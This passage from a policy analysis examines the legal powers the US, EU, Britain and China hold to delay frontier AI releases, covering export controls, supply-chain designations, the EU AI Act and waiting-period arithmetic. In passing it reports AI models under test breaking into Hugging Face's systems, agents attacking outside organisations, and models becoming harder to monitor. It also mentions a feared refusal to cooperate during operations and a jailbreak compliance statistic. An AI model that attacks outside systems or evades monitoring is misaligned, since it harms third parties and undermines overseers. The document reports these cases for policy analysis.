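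Export controls are also poorly suited to delaying a purely domestic release. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, offers a new model only to US citizens and permanent residents and checks their documents before opening accounts. If Commerce controlled the model, Halden's foreign employees would have to stop working with it, but selling it to Americans would not be an export. Commerce could not require a license for those sales, even if the model could break into hospital networks and a criminal in Ohio had an account.

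The June directive stopped domestic use only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from its foreign ones. A developer that expects a similar directive can build nationality checks in advance and keep serving its American users. It would still lose its foreign customers, which is enough reason for most companies to negotiate.

Commerce can adjust the restriction after imposing it. When it restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations, it also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown. Officials who want a restricted release can therefore open access one group at a time.

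### Challenging an export letter

Anthropic did not sue over the June directive, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on 23 June. Legion, a legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, and no ruling on the directive's legality appears to have followed. The withdrawal lets the government argue that a court has nothing left to decide. The government made a similar argument in a long dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating their export, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Officials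 can therefore use a legally doubtful power for a few weeks and drop it before a judge rules.

The 2018 act makes challenges even harder by exempting most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal decisions as arbitrary or badly explained. A developer can still argue that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to win.

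Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knows which technical features concern it, the department could publish an export control in a category meant for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know the threshold before training a model. A published rule would take longer than a letter and would still raise the question of whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

### Emergency economic powers

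The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. A president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The act covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it reaches further than a law about exports. Treasury sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, which suggests that remote access would be less of an obstacle under IEEPA.

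A president can declare an emergency in a day and could do so before a launch. But the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988, stops a president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of this limit. Legion LegalTech argued that the amendment also protects Fable. A model's written answers look more like informational material than its weights do, but no court appears to have decided whether either qualifies.

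The government could try to rely on an existing emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, the order is an awkward basis because it targets technology coming into the country, while Fable is an American product going out. IEEPA also shares the main weakness of export controls, because a release confined to Americans involves no foreign interest unless officials can find one, such as a foreign investor.

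### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it delay a release. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and direct the allocation of scarce materials, services and facilities. It also lets the president demand information from industry, a power President Biden used for his reporting rules in 2023.

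In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic during a contract dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he warned he might designate the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. This would have given the government more access to a model, but it would not have kept one from the public.

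A president might try to use the act to delay a launch by ordering a developer to reserve so much computing power for defence work that it had too little left for customers. This would stretch the act's purpose if the real aim was to keep a model off the market, and a court could ask what the defence work was for. The act's information power is more useful before a launch. It could give the government notice and test results, but not the power to delay the release.

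### Federal purchasing and the Pentagon dispute

The federal government is also a large customer and can refuse to buy a model or set conditions on the purchase. A contract could, for example, require the developer to give 30 days' notice before releasing a new version to anyone. The clause would bind only developers that accepted the contract, but they would have little ground for complaint.

Congress has also let departments exclude suppliers that pose a supply-chain risk to the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested those powers. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave it until 27 February 2026 to agree. That day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and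 Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

A federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the Pentagon's designation violated 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the military procurement statute, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had offered only a four-page memorandum as its written rationale and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but noted that it had kept negotiating with a company it claimed not to trust.

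On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other designation, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, while § 3252 refers to an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. It accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, citing an earlier refusal to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought § 4713 also required malicious intent.

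The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, although the facts were the same. The California court thought the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government only had to win once to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

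On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

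Neither statute lets the Pentagon stop a release to the public. The Justice Department told the California court that the § 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Anthropic presented evidence that exclusion could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

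National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that, after the appeals ruling, the government might also use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A designation for refusing to postpone a launch would be harder to defend, because such a refusal doesn't restrict what the military can do with a model, but it would still worry a company with large defence contracts.

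### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is violating the ban or is about to, so in principle it could act before a release. Unlike export controls, the ban covers sales to Americans.

Deception would be the easier case to prove. If Halden advertised that its model would never help with biological weapons, and its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could ask a court to stop the advertising. Halden could still release the model after correcting the claim.

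An unfairness case could go further, but the FTC would have to show that the release was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the benefits. Halden would reply that any harm came from criminals who misused the model. That isn't a complete defence, because in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about hotel guests' stolen data, a federal appeals court held that a company could be liable even though hackers had directly caused the harm. But those guests were the hotel's own customers, and the thefts had already happened. The FTC would find it much harder to prove, within 30 days and partly from classified tests, that an unreleased model will probably injure people.

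The FTC has restricted AI systems after problems appeared. In 2023, after the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in its stores for years, the FTC obtained a settlement that barred the company from using it for surveillance for five years. No comparable case has delayed the launch of a frontier model.

### The free-speech objection

A developer could also argue that a government order to hold back a model violates the First Amendment. This argument comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a controlled export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to post the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, online.

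In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that source code counts as expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which courts accept only with strict protections. The export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let courts review that decision.

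The case is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also stressed that it was not treating all software as expression.

AI models differ from Snuffle in ways that help the government. Nobody can read billions of weights and understand an argument from them, as a cryptographer can with source code. Open weights come closest to Bernstein's case, since the developer wants to publish a file and researchers study such files to learn how models work. The developer of a hosted model is selling a service and would have to argue that the model's answers are its own speech or that users have a right to receive them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined,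 at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The government can also argue that it is regulating what software does rather than the ideas it expresses. This argument succeeded in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. The government could make a similar argument for delaying a model because it can break into computer networks. A delay would be much harder to defend if officials imposed it because they objected to the model's political answers.

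A prior restraint on speech can be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period and to carry the burden of proof, and it required a prompt ruling by a court. The June directive offered none of these protections, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". A statute with a published test, a 30-day limit and fast judicial review would be much easier to defend in court, even if courts eventually decide that releasing a model is speech.

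Anthropic's First Amendment victory in California protected the company's public statements about AI policy, but the court did not decide whether Claude or its answers are speech.

### Legal power and pressure

A legal power lets officials order a company to delay a release and to punish it if it goes ahead anyway. Pressure works because the company fears what the government might do about something else, such as its contracts, its place among trusted partners or its next model. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 is an example of a company responding to pressure.

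Pressure is more effective when officials have a legal power they can use if a company refuses. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls after the company refused. Politico reported the same sequence. Eight days before the directive, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) had pointed out that the June order did not specify what would happen to developers that stayed out of its voluntary process.

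The threat can work even if the legal power behind it is doubtful, because courts rule too slowly to protect a launch date. The export controls on Fable lasted 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to reject Anthropic's emergency motion and more than six months to decide the case. A developer with a good legal argument could still lose its launch date and several weeks of sales before a judge heard the argument.

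The law sets some limits on how officials can pressure developers. The California court relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from threatening a group's business relationships to suppress its speech. This helps a developer that officials punish for criticising them in public. A developer that quietly refuses to delay a launch has less protection, because a court may see its refusal as an ordinary business decision, much as the D.C. Circuit saw Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

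Pressure also works much better on a company that sells to the government and plans to release another model in three months than on a foreign laboratory that publishes open weights. Rasser argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Washington relies on blunt tools, including emergency export controls and closed-door pressure, because it has no trusted process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies.

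### The powers compared

| Power | What it reaches | Speed | Before launch? | Main weakness or ground for challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Up to 30 days of access | Yes, by consent | Disclaims licensing and cannot compel a delay |
| Export-control letter | Foreign users and foreign employees | Immediate | Yes, if officials know about the model | Remote use may not be an export; poor fit for domestic releases |
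| Published export rule | The same, for all developers above a threshold | Usually months | Yes | The same doubts; free speech if it covers open weights |
| IEEPA | Dealings with a foreign interest | Days, once a president declares an emergency | Yes | Exemption for informational materials; needs a foreign threat |
| Defense Production Act | Supply to the government, and information | Days to months | Yes, mainly for notice and test results | Compels supply and reporting, not delay |
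| Contract terms | Companies that want federal contracts | As fast as the parties can agree | Yes | Binds only companies that sign |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Government purchases and contractors | Immediate in the Anthropic case | Yes, but it doesn't stop a public release | Retaliation, missing procedures, limits of each statute |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices, including domestic ones | Weeks to years | In principle | Hard to prove likely harm before release |
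| Informal request | Any company that fears the consequences of refusing | Hours to days | Yes | No legal force; coercion may violate the First Amendment |

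## What legal power the European Union, Britain and China have to delay a release

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a statute that expressly lets officials restrict a general-purpose AI model or take it off the market. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Britain has no such law. China makes companies pass a government review before they offer most chatbots to the public, but the review mainly concerns the content of the chatbots' answers.

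### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

The EU's powers come in three steps, which Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out.

The European Commission's first power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but Article 91 doesn't specify how much time developers should get.

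The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation but is not required.

The Commission can demand much better access than most voluntary testers get. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), mention model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, while UK AISI and CAISI would have to negotiate for this.

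The third step is a request for measures. *Article 93* lets the European Commission tell a developer to meet its basic duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. That evidence test applies only to measures that reduce a risk, while a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Under a literal reading, the Commission could need less evidence to have a model withdrawn than to demand a better filter. A court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would be wise to finish an evaluation before requesting a withdrawal.

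Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3% for that too, which matches the Act's article on fines.

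The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of these steps. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. A developer might promise to limit access to a model to trusted partners until it has fixed a safeguard. This would resemble OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, except that the promise would have a published legal basis and breaking it could lead to new proceedings.

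### The developer's right to reply

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that developers get the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on product safety. Officials must give their reasons, explain how to challenge the decision, and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards.

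Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

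These rights make the ordinary route too slow for a typical notification window. Suppose the Commission asks Halden, the invented company from earlier, for documents on 1 March 2027 and gets them ten days later. Halden then takes a week to arrange access, and the testers need three weeks. If the Commission proposes a restriction on 8 April, Halden has ten working days, until 22 April, to respond. The Commission could therefore impose the restriction on 23 April at the earliest, 53 days after its first request and 23 days after a launch planned for 31 March. Only the ten working days come from the law, and the other periods are guesses.

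### Stopping a launch before it happens

The Commission can act faster under Article 5(3) of its procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, which lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures expressly include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find prima facie that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The rules set no maximum length for the measures.

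On paper, this is the strongest power any Western government has to stop a release. But releasing a dangerous model doesn't automatically breach the Act. If Halden has notified the Commission, tested the model and added safeguards, officials would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to meet its duty to reduce systemic risks. The case would be easier against a developer that never notified the Commission.

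It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model reaches the market. Apollo Research points to the research exclusion in Article 2(8). According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. A finished model a week from launch falls between these two cases.

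A developer could also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which can explain how to apply a law but can't add to it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability. No court has settled the question, and a judge might be reluctant to lift an order while a serious risk remained.

The Commission has a stronger legal case for acting once anyone in the EU has the model. Freshfields, a law firm, says a developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the course of business, even for free. A release to a few European banks would probably count, so in a staged release the Commission could act during the partner stage, before the public gets the model.

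The EU AI Act applies less clearly to models that stay inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that a model for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. She argues that companies can't assume such models fall outside the Act. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, along with the objections to them. The strongest objection is the Act's exclusion for research, since a developer can describe a lot of internal work as research.

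### Models that never come to Europe

The Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the EU market. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that a developer supplying a model to other companies must clearly and unequivocally prohibit its distribution and use in the EU to stay outside the rules. If a customer offers the model there anyway, the customer takes on the developer's legal duties, and the Commission could then act against that customer. That power would be less useful against open weights, which any European can download for private use whatever the licence says.

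A European ban also gives limited protection from hacking. A criminal in another country could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security team could not use it to look for flaws. Market powers work better against harms that depend on European users having the model.

Something similar happened without a ban when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The EU's powers were in force at the time, but they gave officials no obvious way to obtain the model.

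### How the Commission has used its powers

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

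Virkkunen then met the scientific panel on 9 October, and the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Virkkunen also said companies should not put their own systems on the market if they consider them very dangerous. The Commission did not announce an order to back up her opinion.

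By 24 November, officials had sent both companies further questions (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. They also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and AI researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission appears not to have opened a formal proceeding by then, so its power to restrict a model remained untested.

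Past enforcement suggests that the Commission will open inquiries quickly but take much longer to impose penalties. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers, but did not fine the company until December 2025, almost two years later. The AI Office also seems to have too few staff for its task. A report from Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

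The office's access to models has also depended on companies' goodwill. By May 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered one of its cyber models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators relied on companies to give them access. Since August the Commission has been able to compel access to a model on the EU market, but it still needs skilled testers to make use of that access.

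### Britain can ask

No British statute gives UK AISI a right to test a model or delay its release. Ministers could turn to other laws, but none fits the purpose well.

- **Export controls.** The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. They might use it to stop a British developer sending weights overseas, though the act limits their power to restrict information that someone wants to make generally available to the public. It wouldn't stop an American company from opening its model to British users.
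- **Investment screening.** The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or attach conditions to deals that give someone control of a sensitive business or asset. They could use it if a foreign buyer wanted to acquire a British AI laboratory. An ordinary product launch is not that kind of deal.
- **Data protection.** The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop handling people's data unlawfully. Italy's regulator used similar powers under EU law in March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. But the regulator would need a privacy problem, and a model can be very good at hacking without having one.
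- **Online safety.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine some online services and ask a court to block them. Its powers are aimed at illegal content and harm to children, and it generally acts after a service has failed in its duties.
- **Emergency powers.** Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them.

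Of these powers, only the emergency route might stop a domestic release because of what the model can do. Ministers would have to show that the launch itself threatened an emergency, probably using test results they couldn't publish. They did not use the act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would be unlikely to use it on the basis of their testers' concerns alone.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from government. The law would have secured access to models but might not have included a power to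 stop a release.

Britain's Parliament had still not passed the law in September 2026, when its Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation and a regulator. The committee has some political influence, but it can't require the government to introduce a bill.

Ministers have defended the wait mainly by arguing that existing regulators should control most AI at the point of use, where they understand the risks. A medical regulator, for example, knows more about a diagnostic tool than a new AI regulator would. This argument is much weaker for frontier models, because no single regulator's field covers the hacking ability of a general-purpose model. Ministers also say that cooperation gives UK AISI early access without a legal fight, and they worry that strict rules would become outdated or discourage investment. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed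 its bill partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. A company that must file can't lawfully launch until the authorities accept the filing, so the process works much like licensing.

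The company first assesses its own service. It then sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, a package that includes:

- its assessment report and user agreement;
- its rules for labelling training data;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- the questions it used to test the model.

Provincial officials review the package and test the service, then send the case to the national CAC for a decision. A company building an app on a model that has already cleared the process usually needs only a simpler local registration.

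A technical standard from February 2024, later replaced by a similar national standard, lists 31 risks that the tests look for, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all of them. When the model answers a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from blocking every sensitive subject.

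The first approvals came about two weeks after the rules took effect, but that is a poor guide to the length of a normal review. Baidu, for example, had presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public until 31 August, 168 days later. An employee of another AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. The CAC still cleared 238 services in 2024, about 20 a month. Chinese companies update their models often, which suggests that upgrades to approved services usually have a shorter wait than first filings.

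This record weakens the claim that any approval system would bring AI development to a halt. A published standard helps, because companies can run the tests before they apply. But the system mostly checks for problems that a large set of questions can reveal, so its record doesn't show that a government could test a model as quickly for advanced hacking, help with biological weapons or deliberate underperformance. The 2024 standard advised companies to watch for dangers such as deception, self-replication and malware, but set no pass mark for them.

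Some evidence suggests that content checks leave these other risks uncovered. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights, so the result may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which has filters. The result still casts doubt on whether a content review produces strong safeguards against misuse.

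The filing system also has a gap for open weights. A developer that only publishes weights isn't clearly offering a service to the public, and the rules exclude research and development that doesn't involve one. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI directly and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't create a separate approval for frontier models or open weights. China also controls exports of some AI technologies and could try to extend those controls to weights, but they are separate from the system it uses for chatbots.

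### One week before launch

Suppose Halden plans to release a hosted model worldwide on 31 March. On 24 March testers find that the model can break into hospital software, and Halden refuses to delay the release.

| Government | What it could do by 31 March | Who would lose access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Order urgent interim measures | Users in the EU | Needs evidence of a breach; power before launch is disputed |
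| Britain | Ask again, or try emergency regulations | Nobody, if Halden refuses and ministers don't use emergency powers | No law designed for this |
| China | Withhold approval, or block an unapproved foreign service | The public in mainland China | Review focuses on content |
| United States | Send an export-control letter | Foreign users, and Americans too if Halden can't separate them | Doubtful legal basis for remote use |

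China can delay a release most easily because Halden can't launch there without approval, so officials don't have to do anything. The United States, Britain and the European Union have to act before the release date. The United States has shown that it can act within hours, while the European Commission has never used its power to act urgently.

Only the American letter could also affect users in other countries. If the Commission acted alone, Halden could still launch everywhere else on 31 March. If Halden were releasing open weights, even a successful European order would achieve little unless Halden withheld the files worldwide. The government of the country where Halden has its staff and computers is best placed to make it do so. For most frontier developers, that country is the United States or China.

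## Setting a binding waiting period: length, expiry and the proposals

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union imposes a binding waiting period on frontier models in general. Several American bills and company proposals would give officials a bigger role before or after a release, but few include a waiting period. The best-known figure, 60 to 90 days, does not apply to releases.

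### Adding up the days

The wait doesn't have to last until a dangerous model is safe. It has to last until officials can lawfully order the developer to hold the model back, because the order can then cover the weeks that a repair or a patch takes. A waiting period is long enough if:

days for testing + days for deciding + days for the legal act and compliance ≤ days in the waiting period

A well-prepared team needs one to two weeks for a standard round of tests, and about 25 days if it also retests a repaired version. Decision times are harder to estimate. The government acted against Fable three days after launch but took 56 days to produce the June order, so the table assumes one week if officials have already agreed on a procedure. An American export letter takes effect immediately, and Anthropic complied with one in under five hours, rounded up here to one day. The EU's ordinary procedure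 first gives the developer ten working days (14 calendar days) to reply.

| | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 14 (one round) | 25 (with a retest) | 60 (assumed cut-off) |
| Deciding (assumed) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Immediate order and compliance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 33 | 68 |
| Result | 8 days short | 3 days short | 22 days spare |
| Total if the developer can reply first | 35 | 46 | 81 |
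| Result | 21 days short | 16 days short | 9 days spare |

With a 14-day wait, the decision is the first step to run out of time, because a full round of tests can take all 14 days. A wait this short works only when the danger is obvious. For example, if testers finish in seven days, officials decide in three and the order takes one, the total is 11 days.

With a 30-day wait, the decision is again the first step that doesn't fit, but only by a small margin. A retest and an immediate order leave four days for deciding, and the Fable directive suggests that officials can move that fast. But if the developer has a right to reply before the order takes effect, the legal step doesn't fit even if officials decide immediately. A 30-day wait therefore requires a temporary order that officials can issue first and defend afterwards.

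Ninety days is long enough for every step if the testers stop on time. Without a cut-off, they would probably use most of the window, as in the earlier 90-day schedule, and officials would again get the results in the last few days. Even with a cut-off on day 60, there is not enough time for the developer's right to reply if the decision takes more than 16 days.

On these assumptions, the shortest wait that includes a retest and a prior right to reply is 46 days. A legislature that wanted a shorter wait could choose 30 days and allow one extension for models with worrying results.

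The sums also depend on testers having something close to the final version from the first day. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, files its notice on 1 March but delivers the finished model on 20 March. If a 30-day wait started with the notice, testers and officials would have a combined 11 days. A law should start the waiting period when the developer delivers the model and the accompanying documents.

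### What waiting costs

Epoch AI (2026) found that the lead on its capability index, which combines many test results into one score, lasted a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. A 30-day waiting period would take up about 60% of that time, and a 90-day period would last nearly twice as long. A developer that waited 90 days while its competitors did not would often lose its lead before it could sell the model.

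Developers would lose less than those percentages suggest if the rule applied to everyone. If all the leading developers wait equally long, the best model still leads for about seven weeks, but those weeks start later. Part of the wait would overlap with work that companies do anyway. If Halden already planned 20 days of final tests, a 30-day wait would add ten days to its schedule.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos comes closer to showing what a company loses by waiting alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in describing the loss as large, but Anthropic must have lost something by delaying four months when its rivals didn't.

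A waiting period also delays defenders. Anthropic's customers patched roughly 100 vulnerabilities a day with Claude Opus 4.7, and they could keep using it during the wait, so they would lose only the improvement a new model offered. If the new model doubled their speed, a 30-day wait would postpone about 3,000 patches. A law could avoid much of this loss by letting trusted partners use the model during the wait, but the government would then have to accept the risk of leaks and misuse before testing had finished.

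The hardest drawback to control is the advantage a waiting period gives to developers it doesn't cover. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, notes that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Moonshot published it on 4 November, 62 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If a waiting period had delayed Astra by a full 90 days, the Chinese model would have come out first.

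That is one score on one index, and other estimates of the gap are larger. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A single 30-day wait would use up a sixth of a six-month lead. The loss would not grow by another 30 days with each new model, because developers can train the next one while the last one waits.

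Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him arguing for domestic regulation combined with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, and stronger security against theft and distillation. These measures might slow Chinese developers, but they would not stop an American from downloading an open-weight model that already exists.

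### What happens when the clock runs out

A waiting period needs a rule for what happens if it ends without a decision. American law has used different rules for mergers, drug trials and new chemicals.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies can complete the deal. If the agencies ask for more information before the 30 days end, the companies must wait until 30 days after they supply it, so answering slowly delays their own deal. To block the merger, an agency generally has to go to court.

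A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration. It can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". After a hold, the company has to wait for the agency to lift it. The agency must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its concerns, but the company still can't start the trial if the agency misses that deadline.

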